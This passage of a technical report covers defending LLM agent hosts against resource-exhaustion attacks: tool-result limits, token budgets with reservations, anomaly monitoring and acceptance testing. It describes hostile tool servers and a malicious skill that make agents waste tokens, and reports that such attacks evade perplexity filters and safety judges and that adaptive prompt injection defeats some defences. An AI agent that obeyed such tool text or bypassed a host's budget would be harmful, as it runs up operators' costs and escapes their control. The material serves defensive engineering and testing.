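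The small padding experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that agents can follow short sequences of pages, but it did not compare paging with returning a single long result, or test hundreds of pages. Paging can also use more resources, because each page usually adds another model call. It works best when the agent is likely to find what it needs on the first page or two, and badly when the agent has to add up every row.

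For totals and other calculations, the host can store the full result outside the prompt and give the model a short summary and a reference to the stored copy. The agent then uses another tool to search the copy or calculate from it, and only the answer enters the conversation. MCP supports a version of this by letting a tool return a link to a resource instead of the content. The host still has to apply its size limits when it follows the link.

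Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but apparently not all of it. In the history tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents did well with short summaries of old results and badly with only a note of each result's source. A reference is therefore probably of little use without a summary or a reliable way to retrieve the content.

Stored results also need limits on total size and age, since forgotten files can fill a disk. Under MCP's guidance, a server that issues a reference should check on every use that the caller is allowed to use it, and return a clear error if the reference has expired. The same rules make sense for copies that the host stores.

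### Where the comparison with web servers breaks down

A web server usually uses no further resources on a message after handling it, but a tool result can stay in the conversation and add to the cost of every later model call. By default, nginx accepts request bodies of up to 1 MB, which is modest for a web server. As English text, 1 MB is about 250,000 tokens. At $8 per million tokens, processing that text would cost $2 in one model call and $18 over nine calls without caching. A limit copied from a web server's configuration is likely to be much too high for text that goes to a model.

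Size is also a poor guide to how much work a response will cause. Yu and colleagues found that a one-line notice that a job is still pending can lead to many more calls. MCP's sampling feature lets a server ask the host's model to generate text, so a short request from a server can directly cost the operator money. The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, but the feature is due to keep working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Operators who do not need it should turn it off, and others should count its cost against the task that triggered it.

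A model that receives an error may try other tools, whereas a browser whose request is rejected displays an error and usually stops. The failed OpenClaw run described earlier used more tokens than any successful one. The host should therefore count refused calls as well as successful ones.

### An example configuration

The table shows example limits for a tool that searches a company's documents. The traffic figures are invented, so the settings are not recommendations for other tools. The second column gives the 99.9th percentile of normal use.

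| What the host limits | Normal use | Limit | What the host does at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to connect | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | Retries, if the total deadline allows |
| Silence between pieces of data | 1 second | 5 seconds | Closes the connection |
| Total time, including retries | 6 seconds | 15 seconds | Cancels the call and tells the model that no results arrived |
| Compressed size | 15 KB | 60 KB | Stops reading and returns an error |
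| Decompressed size | 50 KB | 200 KB | Stops decompressing and returns an error |
| JSON nesting | 5 levels | 20 levels | Returns an error |
| Text passed to the model | 9,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Passes on whole passages with a marker and stores the rest |
| Pages per task | 4 | 6 | Tells the model that it cannot have more pages |
| Searches at once, across all tasks | 5 | 8 | Puts the next search in a queue |
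| Searches in the queue | 3 | 16 | Refuses new searches immediately |

The token limit is close to normal use because a result that exceeds it is still usable, but the size limits leave more room, since a call that exceeds them fails. The queue holds 16 searches so that it can clear in about two seconds, with eight searches running at a time and each taking one second.

Suppose the search service hangs during a busy period, when agents are requesting two searches a second. Each of the eight places stays occupied for 15 seconds, so the host can start only about one search every two seconds and soon has to refuse roughly three-quarters of the requests. Agents can't search, but their other tools still work. A circuit breaker would then stop the remaining attempts.

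The cost limits are less reassuring. A normal task might start with a 2,000-token prompt and fetch two 3,000-token pages, one at a time. This takes three model calls and 15,000 input tokens, which cost 12 cents without caching. If a faulty server fills all six pages to the token limit, the task uses 224,000 tokens and costs $1.79. With the same page limit but no token limit, a task with six 200 KB responses would cost about $8.50.

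Even when every limit in the table works, a task can therefore cost about 15 times as much as usual, and an agent with five such tools could incur that cost with each one. Only a budget for the whole task limits the total.

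## Setting budgets for tokens, turns and money

A budget for a whole task is a cap on tokens, calls, time or money that the host enforces and the agent cannot raise.

### Why the host should hold the budget

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the host should make budget decisions, because it has the state of the task and the authorised budget and controls whether another request is sent. An instruction such as "use no more than 100,000 tokens" doesn't reliably limit the model, which usually can't see how many tokens it has used and can exceed the limit if text in a tool response says the task needs more. A tool server can't enforce the budget either, because it receives only its own calls and may be controlled by the attacker. The model provider has accurate token counts but doesn't know what a finished task is worth to the operator.

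The budget covers only requests that pass through the host, so no limit there would have counted the calls made by the Codex script described earlier. Operators should therefore keep provider keys where the agent can't read them.

The host also has to count model calls made by its own supporting software, such as calls for summaries and safety checks. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a component that observed an agent's work and used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. The case comes from a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns in open-source agent projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue doesn't show how common overruns are.

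### Alerts, stops and reservations

Suppose a task has a cap of 100,000 tokens and has used 70,000. The next request contains 25,000 input tokens and allows the model to write up to 8,000, so the request could use up to 33,000.

| Control | What the host does | Tokens used after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at 80,000 tokens | Sends the request, notifies someone and keeps going | Up to 103,000, and more with each later request |
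| Stop after overspending | Sends the request because 70,000 is below the cap, then refuses the next one if the total has reached the cap | Up to 103,000 |
| Reservation before each call | Adds 33,000 to 70,000 and refuses the request before it starts | 70,000 |

An overshoot of 3,000 tokens is harmless, but a single request can be much larger. If the task had used 99,000 tokens and the next request contained 500,000, checking the limit only after each request would let the total reach at least 599,000. At $8 per million tokens, that request would cost $4.

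The task can continue after a refusal. In the example, 30,000 tokens remain, so the host could shorten the history or lower the output limit to 5,000 and try again. It could also ask the model for a short report on what it has finished. The host should reserve perhaps 10,000 tokens for that report, so that if the task fails, the user gets an honest account instead of no response.

When a request fits within the remaining budget, the host reserves the most tokens the request could use and corrects the figure afterwards. If the task had used only 60,000 tokens, the host would reserve 33,000 and send the request. If the model then wrote 1,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the host would record 26,000 as spent and release the other 7,000.

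Sometimes the connection breaks and the host never receives a count of what the request used. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, recommends charging the full reservation in that case and releasing it only if it is certain that the request never started. It also notes that the host's usage counters are separate from the provider's bill, so the operator should compare the two regularly.

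Khan compared several existing controls by running an agent in a retry loop with a spending cap of about half a cent. With step limits, which some developers use instead of spending limits, spending exceeded the cap by up to 1,395 per cent. Cost-tracking tools checked spending after each call, so they let through one call that took it over the cap. Khan's own program reserved budget before each call and never exceeded the cap.

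With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, half a cent was too little for even one call, so the program did not start. A test with Claude Sonnet 4 and a two-cent cap is more informative. All five existing controls exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's program never did. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates did just as well, so an operator doesn't need special software in that case.

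When several agents share a budget, the host must check the balance and reserve tokens in one step that no other agent can interrupt. Otherwise, two agents could both find that 70,000 tokens are spent and each send a request for up to 20,000. Each request fits the budget, but together they could exceed it by bringing the total to 110,000. In Khan's test, parallel agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs when the counter lacked this protection, and never did when it had a lock.

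### How much to reserve

A reservation has to cover the whole input plus the longest output the model is allowed to write. Khan's default method estimates the input from its length in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserved about six times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

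Khan adds a margin by doubling the token estimate for Anthropic's models, because complicated tool descriptions used up to 1.88 times the original estimate with those models.

Large reservations don't increase the bill, because the host releases whatever a call did not use. But they can stop a task while it still has tokens left. Suppose a task needs three calls that each use 10,000 tokens, and the host has to reserve 25,000 for each. The task uses only 30,000 tokens in total, but a budget of 30,000 would stop it at the second call, because the 10,000 already used plus the 25,000 reserved exceeds the budget. To finish, the task needs a budget of 45,000, which covers the 20,000 used by the first two calls and the 25,000 reserved for the third.

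*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) bases its budgets on successful past runs. For each run, it adds each call's reservation to everything spent before that call, and takes the highest total. An operator who switches from stopping runs after they overspend to reserving budget before each call should recalculate the budget in the same way, or ordinary tasks will start to fail.

The output limit may not cover everything the provider bills. According to Khan, some models produce hidden reasoning that falls outside it, and first attempts to allow for this have been off by a factor of ten. The operator can check by giving the model a hard problem with a low output limit and comparing the limit with the billed output. If the billed output is higher, the operator has to rely mainly on the provider's own setting for limiting reasoning.

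### Caps as throttles

Zhou and colleagues tested caps on tokens and tool calls against their own attack. The caps limited the worst-case cost but did not reliably stop the attack, so the researchers describe them as throttles. Even with tight caps, most models often went through a long procedure and still gave a correct answer.

This is less discouraging than it sounds because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent made long tool calls and answered correctly, even if a cap had greatly reduced the cost to the operator. At $40 per million output tokens, a cap of 10,000 output tokens would limit the output cost of an attacked task to 40 cents, compared with at least $2.29 without it. If the user still gets the right answer, most operators would consider the cap a success.

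The remaining cost adds up when many tasks use the same hostile tool. A thousand tasks a day that each use their full 40 cents would cost $400, compared with at most $52 for the same number of normal tasks in that study. The operator therefore needs a daily budget as well as a per-task one. It also makes sense to disconnect a tool when several tasks that use it reach their caps, so that it can't use up the daily budget for other tasks.

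### Four checks before each model call

A single cap on spending can take a long time to stop a task that has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues combined four checks that the host runs before it sends tool results back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

| What the host checks | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
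| Growth since the previous request | 10,000 tokens, or three times the size of the first request if the growth is also above 2,000 tokens |
| Number of calls | Five tool turns in a row, three calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and all three settings stopped every one. The growth check acted first in 40 of the 41. Without it, five of the six types of attack lasted two to four turns longer and incurred 4 to 15 times the cost. Live tests are a useful addition because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence. In the live tests, the four checks stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and the cap on request size mentioned earlier stopped the other two.

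A much simpler rule, a fixed limit of 20,000 tokens, also did well. It stopped all six types of attack, but on average it acted between the fourth and fifth turns and let through 26 per cent of the attack's cost. A version of the growth check acted between the second and third turns and let through 5 per cent. The fixed limit is a reasonable start for an operator who has no limits yet.

The moderate growth check flagged only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. Both had very small first prompts, so ordinary growth looked large in comparison. The false alarm rate could be much higher in practice, because the researchers wrote the tasks, simulated the tool results and allowed at most eight turns. A large documentation page, which Anthropic estimates at 25,000 tokens, would trigger the check immediately.

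The limit of five consecutive tool turns caused far more trouble. It interrupted all 60 runs of longer workflows at the sixth turn, because those workflows had 8 to 12 steps.

Zhang and colleagues then made the depth limit depend on how the retained history was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the spending cap still stopped seven. The researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the rule, so this was not an independent test.

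The full set of checks still stopped all 41 attacks after the change, but this is weak evidence about the new rule because the checks on growth and prompt size stopped every attack before the depth limit could take effect. An agent that keeps asking about a stuck job adds very little to its history, so the host should also keep a limit on total calls that applies no matter how slowly the history grows.

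The settings suit the small, cheap models in the study but are too strict for many other agents. For example, the cost estimates include a ten-call session with small results that makes nine tool calls in a row and costs 52 cents without caching. Nothing is wrong with that session, but it would exceed both the depth limit and the spending limit.

The spending check also stops a session only after it has overspent. In the researchers' tests of the individual checks, the highest cost under all four was $0.105, barely above the cap, but a single call with a 200,000-token history would add $1.60 at $8 per million tokens. An operator who uses an expensive model should also reserve budget before each call.

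### Budgets that grow with progress

A fixed cap has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task, so a stuck task can waste just as much. Zhang and colleagues tried releasing money in stages instead. A task started with a cap of $0.10, which rose to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after the tenth. The host checked each milestone, so neither the agent nor a tool could get more money by claiming progress.

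With this schedule, the agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10. The researchers say this does not show that checking progress helps, because the staged budget was also up to 60 per cent larger. The fixed cap interrupted nine tasks, all after nine of the ten milestones, and a little more money would probably have been enough to finish them. Tasks under the staged budget cost $0.113 on average, more than the fixed cap allowed.

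Run order also affected interruptions. Each schedule went first in half of the 24 pairs, and eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed cap went first. When the fixed cap went second, 42.7 per cent of its input came from the provider's cache, compared with 14.7 per cent when it went first. The second run was therefore cheaper and less likely to reach the cap.

A fairer test would compare the staged budget with a fixed cap of $0.16, randomise the order and prevent one run from using the other's cache. It would also include stuck or attacked tasks. On healthy tasks, the fixed cap would probably do at least as well, since releasing money in stages helps by limiting what a stuck task can waste to the first $0.10.

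### Bounded Autonomy

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 design also ties budgets to progress, but it divides the task into subtasks before the agent starts. For the invoice task, the subtasks could be collecting the open invoices, collecting the recent payments and saving a list of overdue invoices. The agent decides how to do each subtask but can't add new ones.

The host checks each result against the company's own records and unlocks the next subtask only if the check succeeds, even if the agent or a tool reports that the work is done. The host also replaces the conversation from the finished subtask with a short set of facts, which keeps old tool results out of later requests.

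The host gives each subtask one grant of tokens, based on successful past runs and the size of the subtask's first request. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask does not produce another grant. Before each model call, the host reserves from the grant the most tokens the call could use. After the call, it records the tokens used, returns the rest to the grant and checks the result before passing it on.

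The host sets aside 10 per cent of the total budget for recovery. If a subtask runs out of tokens, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary fault, the host can retry it with tokens from this pool. Before each retry, the host checks whether any interrupted action took effect, so that it doesn't repeat a payment. All subtasks share the pool, which is never refilled, and a limit of three retries in total.

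The pool must be large enough for at least one reservation. In the experiments with Qwen3.8-Flash, each call could produce up to 16,000 output tokens, so a 10 per cent pool is useless unless the total budget is well above 160,000 tokens.

The researchers tested the design on 127 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which covers areas such as air travel, retail and telecoms. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the new controls. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

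| Condition | Tokens per task without the controls | Tokens per task with them | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% for both) |
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | From 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Repeated timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | From 43% to 48% |

The controls added almost no overhead on ordinary tasks overall, though token use rose by 9 per cent in telecoms. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, overall token use fell by 1.4 per cent and the success rate rose from 83 to 86 per cent. With only 127 tasks, differences of three to five points could easily be due to chance.

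The controls cut total token use under attack by 22.5 per cent for lasting padding, 76.9 per cent for the large result and 5.1 per cent for timeouts. These totals include the tokens that the tasks need anyway. The controls removed roughly 65, 96 and 30 per cent, respectively, of the tokens that the attacks added. Some of the reduction for lasting padding may have come from tasks that failed early, since the agent completed fewer tasks.

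The design's success against the large tool result is its least surprising, because the design also limits the size of tool results. Token use stayed between about 201,000 and 219,000 even as the researchers made the injected text eight times as long. The size limit alone might explain much of this, but the experiments did not test it separately.

The timeout test produced no more than four false errors per task, so it shows how the agent handles a few failures, but not a tool that stops working permanently.

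The researchers tested recovery separately. Across all intensities, it raised the success rate from 21 to 58 per cent under lasting padding, from 23 to 64 per cent with a large result, and from 31 to 55 per cent under timeouts. On average, the tasks used less than 40 per cent of their recovery tokens. Without recovery, an attacker could have used the controls to interrupt more than two-thirds of the tasks, so a strict budget needs a way to resume interrupted work.

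All of this depends on several trust assumptions:

- No attacker controls the host or the gateway, the part of the host that handles every model and tool call.
- The agent has no credentials that would let it bypass the gateway.
- The provider enforces output limits and reports usage accurately.
- The company has trustworthy records that the host can use to check each subtask.

The last condition suits refunds and bookings, where the host can check a database to see whether the work is done. It is much harder to meet for open-ended research, because the host can check that a report exists but not that it is complete. An ordinary cap with reservations is more practical for such tasks.

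### Who should be responsible

Of the 95 public MCP repositories that Zhang and colleagues audited, 17 had safeguards in their code. Five limited prompt size, seven had rate limits, nine limited the number of calls or steps, and one limited cost. Some had more than one kind, but none had all four. The rate limits probably do little to reduce the operator's bill, because a server that accepts only ten calls a minute can still return very large results.

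A low number is partly expected, because a task budget belongs in neither a server nor connection software. A similar audit of hosts would be more useful. Khan's catalogue gives some evidence about hosts. It includes 12 entries from six agent frameworks that lacked a reliable spending limit.

The maintainers of MCP's Python library also see such limits as the host's job. They pointed out that the library does not feed tool results back into the model.

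Model Context Protocol (2025) requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls and sanitise their output, but only recommends that hosts check results, set timeouts and keep logs. The July 2026 revision keeps both requirements for servers. A hostile server will ignore them, so hosts, which most need the protection, have only recommendations to follow.

The maintainers are right about the total budget, because they can't know what a task is worth when they write a library that carries messages. But that is a weak reason to have no limits at all. Developers often keep default settings, and the pre-release Python library has no default timeout. Generous default limits on time and result size would protect those developers, and others could raise them.

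Default limits can also break legitimate work. Khan mentions that an example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, an agent framework, failed because of the framework's default token limit. The error message should therefore name the limit and explain how to change it.

| Who | What they are best placed to do | Limit they should provide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Decide how much a task is worth | A budget for each task and each day |
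| Developers of frameworks and libraries | Protect users who never change the settings | Generous defaults for calls, time and result size |
| The model provider | Enforce a limit that the operator's software can't bypass | A hard spending cap for each key |
| The tool server's owner | Shorten results before sending them | A maximum result size |

The operator should have final responsibility, because they choose the tools, set the budget and pay the bill. The provider's cap is a backup in case the host's budget fails. The operator should check that the cap actually stops requests, which the Codex user's monthly limit did not. The cap should also be well above normal daily spending, because every agent that uses the key stops when the cap is reached.

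## Detecting abnormal consumption and judging whether safeguards work

A budget limits how much a task can use, but an operator also needs to know which tasks use far more than they should and whether the limits work. Both depend on a record of what each run used.

### What to record for every run

For each model call, the host should record the input and output tokens, the growth of the prompt since the previous call, and the cost. For each tool call, it should record the arguments, the size of the response, the waiting time and any retries. The host also needs a measure of progress that it has verified itself, such as the number of invoices retrieved.

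The table compares two invented runs of the invoice task. In one, the invoicing tool returns nine short notices that the list is not ready before returning it. Both runs end in the same correct answer.

| What the host records | Normal run | Run with nine notices |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 3 | 12 |
| Total input tokens | 21,300 | 73,500 |
| Largest growth between two requests | 5,100 tokens | 5,100 tokens |
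| Repeats of an identical tool call | 0 | 9 |
| Time spent waiting for tools | 4 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Retries by the host | 0 | 0 |
| Input cost without caching | $0.17 | $0.59 |
| Tool calls that produced new records | 2 of 2 | 2 of 11 |

An operator who watched only prompt growth and retries would see no difference between these runs, but the repeated calls make the problem obvious. An oversized invoice list would instead cause a jump in prompt growth without any repeated calls.

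Ordinary code can do this monitoring. The host that Chen and colleagues designed compares recent call arguments, results and verified changes, and flags identical calls, repeated errors and loops without progress. It needs no extra model calls. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes developers who used the tracing tool Langfuse to record the duration, cost and token use of each run. They also monitored runs live for repeated tool calls and for agents getting no closer to a final report. Retrieved log entries took up most of the model's context, so the developers kept only timestamps and messages, which cut that text by about 80 per cent.

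Khan warns that when software cancels a model's reply partway through, the final token count may never arrive. The log should record a missing count as unknown rather than zero.

### What counts as abnormal

Normal use varies, so an alarm needs a baseline from many ordinary runs of the same kind of task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a spread in use of only 1.34 times when a coding agent repeated a task with identical instructions, while Bai and colleagues found a typical spread of two times. An alarm set at 1.5 times the median could work well for one agent and go off constantly for another.

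The baseline also depends on the model. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. Reading a few of the baseline runs can help, because if a tool was already inflating consumption when the operator collected them, the excess will look normal.

### Why a correct answer proves little

In the attacks on tool calls described earlier, agents often wrote tens of thousands of unnecessary tokens and still answered correctly. Even without an attack, high cost is a poor indicator of quality. When Bai and colleagues ranked their four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

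In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues tested whether common security monitors would detect their attack. One monitor was a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model and can catch garbled or unnatural strings. They scored the user's question and the first tool response, kept the higher score, and set the alarm threshold at the highest score among the descriptions of harmless tools. The threshold was between 39 and 94, depending on the scoring model, and the attack scored between 11 and 15, so the filter could not separate it from ordinary tool text. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would probably also flag many harmless tools.

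The researchers also asked the agent's own model whether it should abort suspicious behaviour, and gave the full record of each run to two safety judges, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each of the three flagged the attack in under 3 per cent of runs. They detected OverThink, which plants unrelated problems, much more often, which suggests that they were working as designed. They check for odd or unsafe content, which a long series of harmless calls does not contain.

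To recognise waste, a monitor needs a baseline for how many calls and tokens the task normally takes, and the record of a single run doesn't include one. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend defences based on normal behaviour. A judge model could use the baseline too, but comparing two numbers in code is cheaper. At $8 per million tokens, having a judge read an 80,000-token run would add 64 cents to the run's cost.

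False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of harmless data. If one run in 1,000 is abnormal, a detector with that error rate would raise about 666 false alarms for each abnormal run. With the 0.19 per cent false alarm rate of the growth check described earlier, it would raise about two.

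### What users can see

A user may notice a problem that the monitors miss, but only if the interface shows it. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of using OpenClaw with their malicious skill, Clawdrain. A chat window may show every repeated tool call and its arguments. A terminal that summarises the agent's work may show only brief progress messages. An unattended, scheduled run may show nothing at the time, though the activity is still recorded in the logs and usage data.

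In one successful run of the attack, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent made six more model calls than normal, took 24 seconds longer and used about three times as many tokens. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made nine more model calls, took 56 seconds longer and used about nine times as many tokens. Neither run included a repair, so a counter for failed or corrected calls would have shown nothing. Because the runs used different versions of the attack, they can't show which model makes the attack harder to detect. The study didn't test whether people noticed the extra activity, but few users would find an extra 24 seconds alarming.

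Showing the cost and number of calls next to each answer would help in all three settings, as long as the host supplies the figures. The agent writes the progress messages shown in a terminal, so they can't replace a log. For scheduled runs, someone has to receive the figures afterwards.

### How long problems go unnoticed

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and used eight model providers. The problems went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. People found about 70 per cent of them by reading the system's output, while its 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks mostly kept passing.

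Wu's figures include only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, so they leave out those the tests caught immediately and those nobody has found yet. The system had a single, unusually attentive operator, who classified the incidents with help from an AI model. Most of the incidents were unrelated to resource exhaustion. People noticed them because a message was missing or looked wrong, and neither sign would reveal a run that uses excessive resources but ends in a good answer.

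One incident did involve an exhausted resource, the free quota of a backup model provider. A circuit breaker cut off the main provider and daytime jobs then used up the quota, so an evening summary failed two days in a row with the error "502: Bad Gateway". The backup provider's reply included the reason, but three programs passed the error along and each dropped part of it. Logging the original reply would have made the cause clear immediately.

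The 60-day failure occurred because macOS had blocked a backup. The investigation took weeks, partly because macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. In another incident, the system's message gateway was down for nine hours while three separate alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter silenced even the emergency channel. If an agent's host runs out of memory or connections, any alarms that depend on it can fail too, so they should run on a separate machine and use a separate account.

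Wu also found 67 checks that had run empty code for months and reported success each time. Wu discovered them through the practice of breaking whatever a new check protects to confirm that the check fails. An operator can test a budget in the same way. If the first request of the invoice task contains 3,000 tokens and the operator sets the task's budget to 1,000, the host should refuse to send the request.

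### An acceptance test

Operators use an acceptance test to decide whether an agent is ready for real work. The tester runs the test on a copy of the system, first with normal tools, then with each kind of harmful response, and then with faults that end partway through the run. The requirements in the table are examples for the invoice agent, and each operator should choose their own before seeing any results.

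| Measure | How to measure it | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | The highest cost of any faulty run, including failed calls, retries and safety checks | No run exceeds the $1 task budget |
| Time to stop | The time from the first harmful response until the last billed call ends and its connections close | Under 60 seconds |
| Normal completion | The share of ordinary tasks with correct results, with the safeguards on and off | At most 5 points lower with them on |
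| False interruptions | The share of ordinary tasks that any limit stops | Under 1 per cent |
| Fabrication | The share of runs with missing or altered data that end in a fabrication | No higher with the safeguards on |
| Recovery | The share of interrupted tasks that finish after the fault ends, and the results of new tasks | At least 80 per cent finish, and new tasks work within two minutes |

An agent has to meet all six requirements together. A host that blocked every request would have a very low worst-case cost and no fabrications but complete no tasks, and one that shortened every tool response could meet the cost requirement while causing more wrong answers.

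Time to stop should be measured until spending ends, because several requests can still be in progress when an alarm sounds. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar rule to cost, including the call that triggered a limit in the total. The tester should also calculate the maximum possible cost from the host's limits, because a few dozen runs may not reach it.

Testers should report the share of whole tasks completed, because users need the whole task and the success rate for subtasks can overstate recovery. Chen and colleagues found that under lasting padding, 77 per cent of the subtasks admitted to recovery eventually succeeded, but the agent completed only 58 per cent of whole tasks. Testers should also start some new tasks after the fault ends, since an open circuit breaker, a full queue or a process left running can keep causing problems.

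### How much 60 clean runs prove

If an agent completes 60 ordinary tasks and no limit interrupts any of them, the true rate of false interruptions could still be about 5 per cent. At a 5 per cent rate, the chance of completing 60 tasks in a row without an interruption is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The same rate would mean about 50 false interruptions a day for an agent that handles 1,000 ordinary tasks daily.

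The general calculation finds the rate p at which n clean runs would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of 60 runs is interrupted, the upper bound on the interruption rate is 3/60, or 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below the 1 per cent in the table, the tester needs about 300 runs with no interruptions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers the same rule and says they should also ask how thoroughly a study's investigators looked for harm. In an agent test, a usage limit might cut a task short without an error message, so the tester has to check the results as well as count the errors.

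The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work. Zhang and colleagues' revised depth limit interrupted none of 60 long workflows, but those runs meet neither assumption. They were three repeats each of 20 designs. If repeats of a design always behaved alike, there would be only 20 observations, and the upper limit would be about 14 per cent. The workflows also guided the design of the depth limit, so even 14 per cent is too optimistic for new tasks.

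Users don't care which limit interrupted them, so the seven workflows that the spending cap stopped count too, which makes the relevant rate 12 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 22 per cent. There is better evidence for the growth check, which flagged none of 210 different harmless tasks in the main test set. That puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 1.4 per cent.

A safeguard can look better than it is when its test results include runs in which it had nothing to do. Khan's budget program had no overruns in 382 live sessions, which puts an upper limit of about 0.8 per cent on the overrun rate. But in some of those sessions the task ended on its own or the program refused to start, so those sessions are little evidence of how well it stops a task in progress.

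Comparing completion rates takes even more runs. If about 90 per cent of tasks succeed, 60 runs with the safeguards and 60 without give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 280 runs with the safeguards and 280 without, although using the same tasks in both sets usually reduces the number needed.

### Recorded attacks and attackers who adapt

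In a replay test, the tester feeds a recorded attack to the safeguards and checks when they would have stopped it. Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 such recordings. Replay takes almost no resources and gives the same result every time, but a recorded attack can't adapt after a limit blocks it. The recording also can't show what the agent would have done next, such as trying another tool.

Live tests show how the agent reacts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' live set-ups, the safeguards blocked all 10 attack sessions and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish. By the same formula, up to about 26 per cent of similar attacks could still get through. Live attacks may also follow a fixed plan, and none of the six types in that study adapted to the defence. The researchers wrote seven more traces with the limits in mind, but they tested these only offline, and the traces cover only strategies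 they thought of.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed prompt injection attacks with adaptive ones, whose text is revised in response to the defence. Some defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed in up to 50 per cent of cases against adaptive ones. The 50 per cent figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it overstates the average risk. These attacks also aimed to change the agent's behaviour, whereas an exhaustion attack only has to waste resources. Still, a detector tuned on known attacks is likely to be vulnerable to adaptive ones too.

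An adaptive test can also find nothing because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence against prompt injection with an automated attacker that got no feedback it could use to improve, and did not count the result as evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks. An operator who hires a security team should first have it attack a test copy with the safeguards off. If the team can't run up costs there, its failure against the protected copy is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

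Adaptive testing matters more for detectors than for hard limits. If the host reserves tokens before every call and the provider enforces the output limit, no wording in a tool response can raise the budget. Testers then need to confirm that every model call passes through the host and that the token counts are right. But an adaptive attacker can still try to use up the whole budget or trigger interruptions, so the security team should report completed tasks as well as costs.

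Replays are still useful after each update for confirming that a limit still works. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from happening again. An operator can therefore save every real incident as a replay, run them all whenever the model, the tools or the host changes, and reserve live tests for problems that nobody has recorded yet.
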